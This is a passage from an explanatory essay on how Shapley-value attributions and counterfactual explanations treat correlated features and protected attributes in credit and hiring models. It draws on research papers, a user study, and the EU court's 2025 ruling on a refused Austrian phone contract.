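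Chen and colleagues hoped that analysts might not have to choose between model and data if they rewrote the features as independent factors. This is possible for the invented lender, because the sum of income and debt is independent of the gap between them. The score is 0.5 × sum + 1.5 × gap, and both versions of the attribution now give the applicant −1 for the sum and 0 for the gap, without querying the model on points outside the data. But the opposite lender's score, 0.5 × sum − 1.5 × gap, gives this applicant the same attribution, so neither version can be used to tell which lender has the absurd rule.

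### Still unsettled in 2026

Researchers have continued to argue for staying near the data. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) argued against unrealistic queries, and two of the researchers who had argued for interventional values, Blöbaum and Minorics, later moved partly towards this view. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), which they wrote with Faaiz Taufiq, points out that a model can match the ground truth on all real data and still have very different Shapley values from it, purely because of how the model behaves elsewhere. They kept interventions on the inputs but restricted them to the manifold.

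In their July 2026 taxonomy, Sarpong and Commey call keeping queries on the data manifold the principled fix for unrealistic inputs. For tabular data, however, they recommend reporting interventional values by default and discussing observational values when the correlation between features is structural and meaningful. These two recommendations are hard to follow together, because computing interventional values requires queries off the manifold whenever features are strongly correlated. Sarpong and Commey are firmer that anyone who publishes an attribution should state whether it is interventional or observational.

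Two months later, *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) noted that recent versions of a popular SHAP tool use the interventional version by default. It argued that the observational version is the relevant choice for someone who wants to know which features carry information about the prediction in the population that produced the data. Chen and colleagues took a similar position six years earlier.

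A user study gives little reason to prefer either version. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) showed eight kinds of Shapley value to 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, who reviewed cases alongside a model's score. Over 3,735 reviews, no kind reliably made their decisions more accurate than no explanation. Observational values raised the odds of a more confident answer by 58 per cent, and values that used counterfactuals as baselines raised them by 55 per cent. Interventional values had no clear effect on confidence.

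The observational values in this study were rough. They came from a fast approximation that agreed with a slower reference calculation about the most important feature only 63 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the interventional values. The participants were also judging other people's cases, not trying to change a decision about themselves. Still, if a lender gives its staff observational attributions because they seem more realistic, the staff may become more confident in their decisions without making better ones.

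## Which attributions reveal reliance on a protected attribute

Observational attributions can assign importance to a feature that the model does not use, as they did with body mass index in Chen and colleagues' mortality model. Some researchers consider this an advantage when the feature is sex or race. A model that does not use sex can still disadvantage women through other features that differ between women and men, and an attribution of zero for sex might hide this. Others reply that a nonzero attribution for an unused feature is also misleading, because it obscures whether the model uses sex at all.

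### The objection to mixing people together

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (ICLR 2021), Christopher Frye and five colleagues argue for observational values, which they call "on-manifold". Their term for interventional values is "off-manifold".

Its first objection is that the interventional method creates unrealistic inputs by mixing features from different people. Faculty's *Why you should care about on-manifold explanations* (2020), a short introduction for general readers, gives the example that this could produce a 20-year-old who has been driving for 21 years. The training data included nobody like this, so the model's output may be erratic.

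Frye and colleagues tested this on 10,000 artificial data points, each with 20 features, for which they knew the right explanation. In a normal point, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the outliers, which made up 1 per cent of the data, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An outlier detector identified every outlier correctly, so a good explanation should give the five largest attributions to those five features. Interventional values failed this test for about a quarter of outliers with little noise and for two-thirds with the most noise. Observational values failed far less often.

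The detector's output was reasonable here, because mixing a normal point whose features are near 0 with one whose features are near 1 does produce an outlier. The interventional method therefore compared each real outlier with many artificial ones, which made it hard to see what was unusual about the real one. This is a good reason to use observational values to explain why a case stands out from real cases.

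Another of their examples gives some support to the other side. It has two features, which they suggest thinking of as disease severity and treatment intensity. Half the patients are severely ill, and 90 per cent get the treatment that matches their condition. Intensive treatment lowers the predicted risk of death from 20 to 10 per cent in mild cases and from 90 to 80 per cent in severe ones. When Frye and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the model's accuracy between the features, the observational share for treatment was positive, but the interventional share was negative, as if the model would do better without it.

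But for a severely ill patient who receives intensive treatment, the treatment has, on these figures, an interventional value of −5 percentage points and an observational value of +11. The observational value is positive because intensive treatment is a sign of severe illness. A doctor who took it as the treatment's effect would think the treatment was increasing the patient's risk.

### Two ways to estimate observational values

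Calculating an observational value directly requires finding people who match a given person on several features, and most datasets contain too few of them. Frye and colleagues propose two solutions.

The first is a generative model that takes incomplete records and generates realistic values for the missing features. The program then averages the classifier's output over these values. The same generative model works for any classifier trained on the same data.

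The second is a network, g, that learns to predict the classifier's output f from an incomplete record. Training minimises the average of |f(x) − g(x_S)|², where x_S contains only the known features. The best g returns the average output among people who share those features, which is the observational v(S). This method needs a new network for each classifier, but it was more accurate and needed about a tenth as many queries. The table shows the average squared error of each approach.

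| Data | Interventional filling-in | Generative model | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.044 |
| Abalone (a shellfish) | 0.065 | 0.029 | 0.020 |
| Census incomes | 0.034 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.045 | 0.026 | 0.012 |

The error can't reach zero because an incomplete record doesn't fully determine the classifier's output. On the drug data, where Frye and colleagues could calculate the observational averages directly, the lowest possible error was also about 0.044.

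### When the attribution for sex falls to zero

Frye and colleagues trained a network on data from 49,000 people in the 1994 US census to predict who earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The retrained network had the same accuracy, 85 per cent, and made the same prediction as the original for over 98.5 per cent of people. The average interventional value for sex fell to zero, while the observational values remained similar. Frye and colleagues conclude that interventional values can hide a model's implicit dependence on a sensitive attribute.

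A model that doesn't use sex as an input can give every real person the same score as one that does, when other inputs reveal sex. Census records, for example, often list people as "husband" or "wife", and a model could use those entries instead. Any two models that agree on all real data have identical observational attribution values, though their interventional values can differ.

The penalty targeted the direct dependence that interventional values measure, so a value of zero correctly indicated that the second network did not use the entry for sex. The paper does not compare that network's predictions for women and men, so it is less clear whether the network still disadvantaged women. The two networks could have disagreed about as many as 700 people, and these may have been the people whose predictions had depended on sex. In addition, the observational values came from the generative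 model, which achieved less than half the improvement that direct prediction achieved on the census data.

Interventional values have a serious weakness in an audit, because a model's owner can make the explanations look harmless by manipulating how the model behaves on inputs unlike real data.

Frye and colleagues also show that as a model approaches the true probabilities, the observational v(S) approaches p(y | x_S), the probability of the outcome given the known features. They checked this with a forest that used people's consumption of ten other drugs to predict whether they had taken LSD. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 possible sets of features and measured how much each feature improved accuracy. The results agreed with the observational values for the original forest.

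Observational values are a good guide to which features carry information about the outcome. But the model f does not appear in p(y | x_S), just as the classifier dropped out of Artelt and Hammer's search for a constrained counterfactual. If sex helps to predict income in the population, a perfectly accurate model normally has a nonzero observational value for sex, whether or not it uses sex.

### A company that hires only men

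*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) had already described the opposite danger. In its example, a moving company uses a model to choose staff. Of the applicants, 10 per cent are women who are not good lifters, 40 per cent are men who are not good lifters, and 50 per cent are men who are. The table gives the attributions for a man who is a good lifter and gets the job. The first two rules come from the paper, and the last row applies the same calculation to a rule that ignores sex.

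| Who the model hires | Interventional values (sex, lifting) | Observational values (sex, lifting) |
|---|---|---|
| Any man | 0.10, 0 | 0.05, 0.05 |
| Men who are good lifters | 0.05, 0.45 | 0.028, 0.472 |
| Anyone who is a good lifter | 0, 0.50 | 0.028, 0.472 |

Under the first rule, the company hires on sex alone, but the observational values assign half the credit to lifting. An investigator might conclude that the company based its decisions equally on lifting and sex.

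The last two rules make the same decision about each current applicant, so their observational values are identical. They differ only for a woman who is a good lifter, whom one rule would hire and the other would reject. Only the interventional values reveal this difference.

When the model ignores sex, sex has an observational value of 0.028 only because it correlates with lifting, so the value depends on the applicants as well as the model.

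### Direct use and unequal effect

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, that a high Shapley value for age or race shows that the attribute plays a substantial role in the decision, which may raise ethical or legal concerns. Which concern it raises depends on the kind of Shapley value. Discrimination law in the United States distinguishes disparate treatment, which is about how an organisation makes its decisions, from disparate impact, which is about their unequal effect on groups.

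Interventional values are better for detecting direct use of an attribute, the plainest form of disparate treatment. Observational values can reflect unequal effects, but they measure them poorly. The rule that hires every good lifter accepts 56 per cent of men and no women, yet the observational value for sex is only 0.028 because sex shares the credit with lifting. If the model used several features correlated with sex, the credit could be divided further. Comparing hiring rates would show the disparity much more clearly.

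Proxies complicate the legal distinction. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) points out that postcodes, surnames and occupations can carry the same information as a protected attribute, so using them can arguably amount to disparate treatment. It cites a US Federal Reserve definition under which a feature is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely through its association with a group. Neither kind of Shapley value distinguishes a surname, which might meet that definition, from lifting ability, which would not because it matters for the job.

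*Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) estimates from US mortgage data that race raised the refusal rate by 1.9 percentage points directly and by another 6.1 points through factors such as credit scores and debt relative to income. SHAP attributed only 0.8 points to race. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the SHAP figure describes a classifier trained to predict refusals, while the causal estimates describe the refusals themselves. Still, an auditor who looked only at the attribution for race would have missed most of the estimated disparity.

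Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes looking at the attributions for all the features. If a second classifier can predict each person's group from their Shapley values better than chance, the model is treating the groups differently. This test can catch biases that cancel out in the final decisions. But it would also flag the company that hires any good lifter, because men and women would have different attributions for lifting.

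Another of Ferrara's tests checks whether group membership still affects people's rankings after accounting for the features relevant to the task. The lifting rule would pass that test if the auditor accepted lifting as relevant.

### An earlier case for observational values

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, argue for observational values for reasons that don't involve protected attributes. They treat v(S) as an estimate of the model's prediction from incomplete information, and the observational average is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error. They warn that Kernel SHAP, the approximation from Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper, can give very wrong explanations when features are correlated.

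In simulations with three features, Kernel SHAP did well when the features were independent, but in the simplest experiment every alternative beat it once the correlation between features exceeded 0.05. In a test with ten features and skewed data, its average error was 1.18, compared with 0.20 for the best new method. These errors are distances from the observational values, which the paper treats as the true ones, so the tests show that the new methods estimate those values well but not whether an auditor should want those values.

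Aas and colleagues also explained predictions of mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. Under their method, a group of features raised one customer's predicted risk more than any other group did, but under Kernel SHAP the same group lowered it the most.

One suggestion is to add up the attributions of correlated features and report the total. If the protected attribute is sex, for example, a large influence would no longer look small merely because the credit was split between sex and its proxies. But the total would not show whether the model had used sex itself or only the proxies.

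### Attributions based on causes

*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) argues that interventional and observational Shapley values both misrepresent causes. In its example, salary depends on education and seniority, age affects both, and education also affects seniority. Interventional values give age no credit because it does not appear in the salary formula. Observational values do give age credit, but they treat education as if it could influence age, because someone's degree is evidence of how old they are.

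The do-Shapley value instead uses v(S) = E[Y | do(S = s)], where Y is the outcome. This intervention changes the person's actual attributes rather than only the recorded values. Changing education affects seniority but not age, while changing age affects education and seniority. Under the example's equations, older employees have a 69 per cent chance of a high salary and younger ones 29 per cent. The do-Shapley value credits age with this influence on salary.

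We can apply the same idea to the moving company, assuming that sex affects lifting ability and that nothing else affects both. The do-Shapley value for sex is 0.10 if the company hires any man, 0.078 if it hires only men who are good lifters, and 0.028 if it hires anyone who is a good lifter. The value distinguishes all three rules and still reflects the last rule's effect on women. Computing it requires scoring a woman who is a good lifter, so this method does not stay on the data manifold either.

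The main difficulty is specifying what causes what. Parafita and colleagues make the calculation more practical by training one causal model of the data instead of using a separate formula for every set of features. But they assume the analyst already knows the causal graph, and acknowledge that mistakes in it affect the results. In a demonstration with diabetes data, they drew the graph using common sense and warned that the medical conclusions were not necessarily rigorous. A lender and a regulator who disagreed about how sex affects income could get different attributions for the same model.

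### Which explanations people find clear

An attribution that describes a model accurately can still be hard to follow. In their April 2026 study of Shapley values, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also asked participants whether the explanations were clear. Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, although most of the others knew something about machine learning.

The cases came from five datasets, covering maternal health, income, card fraud and two kinds of credit. Participants saw the model's risk score for each case. In all but a comparison group of cases, they also saw a chart of the four largest attributions, with short sentences describing them. They judged whether each case was a risk, rated their confidence, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing.

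The table shows five of the eight versions. The odds for clarity are relative to the average explanation, and those for a correct decision are relative to having no explanation.

| Version | How it fills in missing features | Odds of "clear" | Odds of a correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint-marginal | draws each one separately | 1.52 | 1.19 |
| Observational | follows what the known features predict | 1.23 | 0.99 |
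| Interventional | draws them together, ignoring the known features | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| Uniform | treats every value in a range as equally likely | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Zero baseline | sets them all to zero | 0.57 | 1.04 |

The clearest version, joint-marginal, uses even less realistic inputs than the interventional one because it also ignores correlations among the missing features. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues suggest that explanations that are true to the model may be easier to follow. But the uniform and zero-baseline versions also use unrealistic inputs, and participants found both more confusing than average. The joint-marginal version's lead in clarity over the observational one could also be due to chance.

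None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, so the clearest explanation did not reliably lead to better decisions. The model's mistakes had a much larger effect. Each step up on the study's measure of error in the model's score cut the odds of a correct decision by 81 per cent, which suggests that participants largely followed the score.

Participants were not asked to look for discrimination, so the study cannot show which version would best help an investigator notice that a model relied on sex. The chart showed only the four largest attributions, which might have made this reliance harder to notice with any version, because sex would be left out if its credit was spread across several proxies.

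## A refused phone contract: what explanation a person is owed

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her as a poor credit risk. The customer, called CK in the court papers, wanted to know why. Her dispute reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which had to decide what companies must tell people about such decisions. One sentence of its judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), comes close to describing a counterfactual explanation.

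### An explanation that contradicted the decision

The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that scores people's creditworthiness. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase comes from Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Dun & Bradstreet had told her that it gave equal weight to certain socio-demographic data, and it went to court arguing that trade secrecy protected everything else. In October 2019, a federal court held that this information was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at her score.

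That decision was final, but Vienna's city council, which had to enforce it, rejected CK's request because it considered that the company had met its obligation. The company had told her nothing new. CK challenged the council's decision at the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what she should receive. The expert's list included the personal data behind the score (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to each of her details, and the ranges within which different entries received the same value. The company would also have to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

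According to the Vienna court, the information CK received included a score that showed very good credit standing, yet the profile behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. If the court was right, the company had explained a score that did not produce the decision. Neither a nearest nor a constrained counterfactual could fix that, because both have to start from the model the company actually used.

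### What the Court required

On 27 February 2025, the CJEU held that CK could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her personal data went into the decision, and the company cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse. Handing over a formula or describing every step of the calculation would not be enough, since neither would be concise and intelligible. The company must also explain how it arrived at the result that led to the refusal, if that result differed from the one it gave her.

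The judges then suggested that, for profiling of this kind, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a variation in her data "would have led to a different result", but they left the choice to that court. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on a consumer-law blog, goes further than the judgment and says companies must provide this information. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), is closer to the judgment and says that providing it could be appropriate.

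The Court did not discuss data manifolds, or how a company should choose among the many variations that would have changed a result. We can only infer what the ruling implies about those questions, but two parts of its wording seem relevant.

One requirement is that the company explain what it "actually applied". If its scoring system rejects impossible entries before it scores anyone, that check is part of the procedure, and a counterfactual should respect it. A data manifold that someone estimates afterwards to make the explanations more realistic played no part in the decision.

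The other is the reference to the extent of a variation. The invented applicant's constrained counterfactual is a variation that would have led to a different result. But an applicant who took it as the extent of the change required would think that income had to rise twice as much as it needed to, and that debt had to rise too.

The Court also held that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a law that, as a general rule, excluded access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

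Wachter and colleagues recommended counterfactuals partly because they disclose little about the algorithm. Constrained counterfactuals disclose less than nearest ones, which can reveal the whole decision boundary of a linear rule. A company may therefore have a commercial reason to prefer constrained counterfactuals, however useful they are to customers. An authority that examines the protected information can ask for both kinds.

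In March 2025, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial services about the right to information on credit scoring. The judgment may affect lenders more widely, because the EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit also covers automated creditworthiness assessments, as *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* points out.

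### Three aims and three requests

Wachter and colleagues thought the GDPR offered little support for any of their three aims for explanations: helping a person understand a decision, contest it and get a better one in future. On their reading, the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation, Article 15(1)(h) required only general information about a system, and nothing explicitly connected explanations with the right to contest a decision.

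The CJEU has since taken a different view on each point. It found "a genuine right to an explanation", covering how the system works and the result for the person concerned. It held that the main purpose of this right is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. The Court did not address advice on how to get a better decision next time. The 2017 paper's legal analysis is therefore out of date, but the Court thinks the kind of explanation the paper proposed may satisfy the law.

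Whether a nearest or a constrained counterfactual would serve CK better depends on what she asks. The scoring rules in the examples below are invented, because the public documents do not show how her score worked.

**"Which of my details made the difference?"** The nearest counterfactual answers this question better than a constrained one. Suppose the score penalises CK's postcode and ignores age, but residents of the better-scoring postcodes tend to be older. The nearest counterfactual changes only her postcode. A constrained one may also make her ten years older to match the typical resident there, and she could not then tell which change mattered.

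Wachter and colleagues compare such an explanation to an account of somebody's beliefs. A person might trust a colleague because the colleague is a Capricorn. Saying that the person would not trust the colleague if the colleague had a different star sign is true and informative, even though star signs have nothing to do with honesty. Likewise, an explanation of CK's score should report that the score relies on postcodes, whether or not postcodes predict unpaid bills.

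The nearest counterfactual can also fail to meet this request. If a score uses hundreds of inputs, the closest change may adjust all of them slightly, which would hardly be concise or intelligible. The company could avoid this by using a distance measure that favours changing few inputs, without requiring the result to resemble real data.

**"Was there a mistake, or did you hold my sex against me?"** CK can check her data for errors under the general right of access, which the CJEU distinguished from the right to an explanation. But finding an error does not show whether it affected the result. If the company recorded the wrong postcode, CK needs to know what her score would have been with only the postcode corrected. A constrained search could exclude that corrected profile, as with the mistyped income in the first section.

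The 2017 paper also shows how a counterfactual can expose possible discrimination. In its test on law students, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race, while those for white students did not. According to one, a black student would have had an average predicted grade if they had a higher entrance exam score and "were 'white'". Wachter and colleagues conclude that, under the distance measures they used, a counterfactual that changes race shows that the person's treatment depended on race. But if CK's counterfactual left her sex unchanged, her sex might still have affected the score. To check, she would need the company to change only that entry and report the new result, and even this would not reveal whether another feature acted as a proxy for sex.

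A realistic comparison may still help CK contest the decision. The CJEU's Advocate General, an adviser who gives an opinion before the judges rule, suggested that anonymised examples of similar cases could help CK understand the decision, but the judges did not adopt this suggestion. If the company had accepted a real customer almost identical to CK, she could ask what justified the difference, and the company could not dismiss the comparison as hypothetical. A search limited to members of the dataset would find such a customer.

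How much an explanation helps depends on what happens after the applicant challenges the decision. Wachter and colleagues point out that if a human reviewer makes a fresh decision and disregards the algorithm, the reasons for the original decision will have little practical effect. If the algorithm is still involved, an explanation can reveal an incorrect entry, a doubtful inference or a flaw in the algorithm's reasoning.

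**"What should I do before I apply again?"** The case for the constraint is strongest for this question, because in the credit experiments constrained advice tended to remain valid after the model changed, though following it took more effort. But the constraint would do little for CK if her score depends on her date of birth, address and sex. An older customer in another district is a realistic profile, so the constraint would allow it, but CK can't change her age and won't move house for a €10 phone contract. She needs the company to search only among changes she is willing and able to make, and to tell her if it finds none.

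### Recourse first or understanding first

A company might answer all three requests with advice, such as telling CK to pay her bills on time for a year and then reapply. The advice could be useful, but it probably would not satisfy Article 15(1)(h) if she still could not tell which of her data the company had used.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, argue on philosophical grounds against relying on such advice. They describe a "recourse-first" view, which holds that it is ethically better to give people feasible and actionable counterfactuals. They instead defend an "understanding-first" view, which prioritizes explanations that help people understand the decision.

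Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argued in 2020 that to plan their lives, people need to know reliably which steps will achieve their goals, and that recourse gives them this knowledge. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept that recourse has attractions, but reply that understanding also helps people plan, because it is useful to know which possibilities are closed.

In their main example, a bank refuses a loan to a 65-year-old. The applicant would have received it if they had been five to ten years younger, or if they had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 a year more. The example assumes that age had the most weight in the decision and that the counterfactual about age was the closest to the decision boundary. The applicant can act only on the counterfactual about debt and income. But if the bank mentions only debt and income, the applicant will not learn that age was the main obstacle, and may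 miss grounds for a complaint.

This is a strong objection to reporting only actionable changes, but less clearly an objection to requiring plausible ones. A 58-year-old with the same income and debts may be an ordinary customer, so a search confined to the data manifold could return the counterfactual about age. Only a rule against changing age would exclude it. The same applies to the law student, since a white student with a slightly higher exam score is realistic.

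Sullivan and Kasirzadeh address the manifold more directly when they discuss impossible inputs. If developers trained a model in a way that allowed it to rely on physically impossible combinations, they consider it "fair game, if not necessary" for counterfactuals to include them. If the developers prevented such combinations, the explanation method should exclude them too.

This leaves the usual case unclear. Most developers train a model on real records, which don't include impossible combinations, but they don't stop the model from giving decisions about such combinations. A reasonable extension of the rule would be to look at how the system in use handles an odd profile. If it would return a decision, that decision is part of its behaviour, but if it would reject the profile as invalid, there is no decision to explain.

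Sullivan and Kasirzadeh raise three objections to the recourse-first view. One is that recourse shifts responsibility onto the person who received the decision. They imagine a fire that spreads quickly through a block of flats because the developer used flammable materials, against safety regulations. A landlord offering the tenants "recourse" could say that the fire would not have spread if they had kept furniture and books away from the walls and installed several fountain walls. This would be true, and the tenants could take these precautions in their next home, but it would hide who was at fault.

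The comparison is somewhat loaded, because the landlord has broken the law, whereas a bank that refuses a heavily indebted applicant may have done nothing wrong. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh agree that the applicant is sometimes responsible. But an applicant who receives only advice cannot tell whether that is true in their case.

Second, they object that recourse rests on hidden assumptions about people's lives. Advice to become an engineer instead of a teacher leaves out the cost of retraining and the job market. Advice to cut non-essential spending requires someone to decide what is essential, and the applicant may consider donations to their church essential.

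The third charge is that a company can search for an explanation that suits it, because a single decision can have thousands of valid counterfactuals. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare this to p-hacking, in which researchers keep adjusting their analysis until they get a statistically significant result. A company could hide a bias this way, or give different people conflicting explanations of the same decision.

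The manifold constraint adds to this freedom because the designer must choose a density threshold or train a generative model. Changing the threshold alone moved the invented applicant's counterfactual. An unconstrained search involves fewer choices, but the designer still has to pick a distance measure. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh recommend that developers record their assumptions and methods in advance and keep to them, even if the resulting explanation is unwelcome. That would be a sensible safeguard for either kind of counterfactual.

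They also consider three objections.

- **Recourse already provides some understanding, since it shows one change that would have altered the decision.** They accept this, but distinguish the core reasons for a decision from peripheral ones. The tenants learn something true about fires from the advice on fountain walls, but they do not learn why this one spread.
- **If many counterfactuals are true, no single one can be *the* reason.** They reply that some true reasons have more influence than others. They admit that counterfactual methods may be badly suited to finding the most influential ones, in which case developers should use something else.
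- **People want advice they can act on.** They have no objection to providing it, as long as people always receive an explanation aimed at understanding as well. Where the two differ, they would call the advice a recommendation.

The last reply makes the view much easier to accept, because a company could give CK both an explanation and a recommendation. It also reduces the conflict over the constraint, which could apply only to the recommendation. But the chapter gives no method for finding the core reasons, and the second reply does not settle whether a nearest counterfactual would identify them.

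### The main reason and the smallest change

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh take their idea of a principal reason from *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, a 2020 paper by Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan. The paper examines explanations that pick out a few features, either by naming those that counted against a person or by describing a change that would have helped. It identifies several assumptions that the usefulness of these explanations depends on.

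One assumption is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Another is that population data are enough to compare how hard different features are to change. Methods make this second assumption when they divide each change by how widely the feature varies. Postcodes vary a great deal between people, but that does not make it easy for CK to move. A density constraint does not solve this problem, because it also relies on how features are distributed across the population.

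The paper also questions the assumption that features matter only to the decision. Moving house might improve CK's credit score, but it would also affect her rent, her journey to work and where any children she has go to school. Such explanations also tend to assume that the model will stay the same, that increasing a feature that helps an applicant will never start to count against them, and that there are only two possible outcomes. The last assumption fails when a lender sets different interest rates for different applicants.

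In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses an application to give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the lender to indicate the principal reasons, but the lender does not have to say what change would have led to approval. For credit scores, the regulation's official commentary accepts several ways of choosing the reasons, including picking the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average applicant.

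This method and a counterfactual search can point to different features. Suppose someone with an average income and a debt 0.1 above average applies to the invented lender, which still computes 2 × income − debt and requires a score of at least 0. The applicant scores −0.1 and is refused. Income contributed the same as it does for an average applicant, so the whole shortfall comes from debt, and a notice based on the average would give debt as the reason. But a unit of income counts for twice as much as a unit of debt, so the smallest change to a single feature that would reverse the refusal is raising income by 0.05. A search confined to the line debt = income returns (0.05, 0.05), which raises income by 0.05 and cuts debt by 0.05.

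All three answers are accurate. An applicant who wants to know why they scored below average should be told about their debt, and one who wants to know how narrowly they missed approval should be told about their income. The constrained counterfactual describes a typical customer the lender would approve, but it does not show that either change alone would have been enough.
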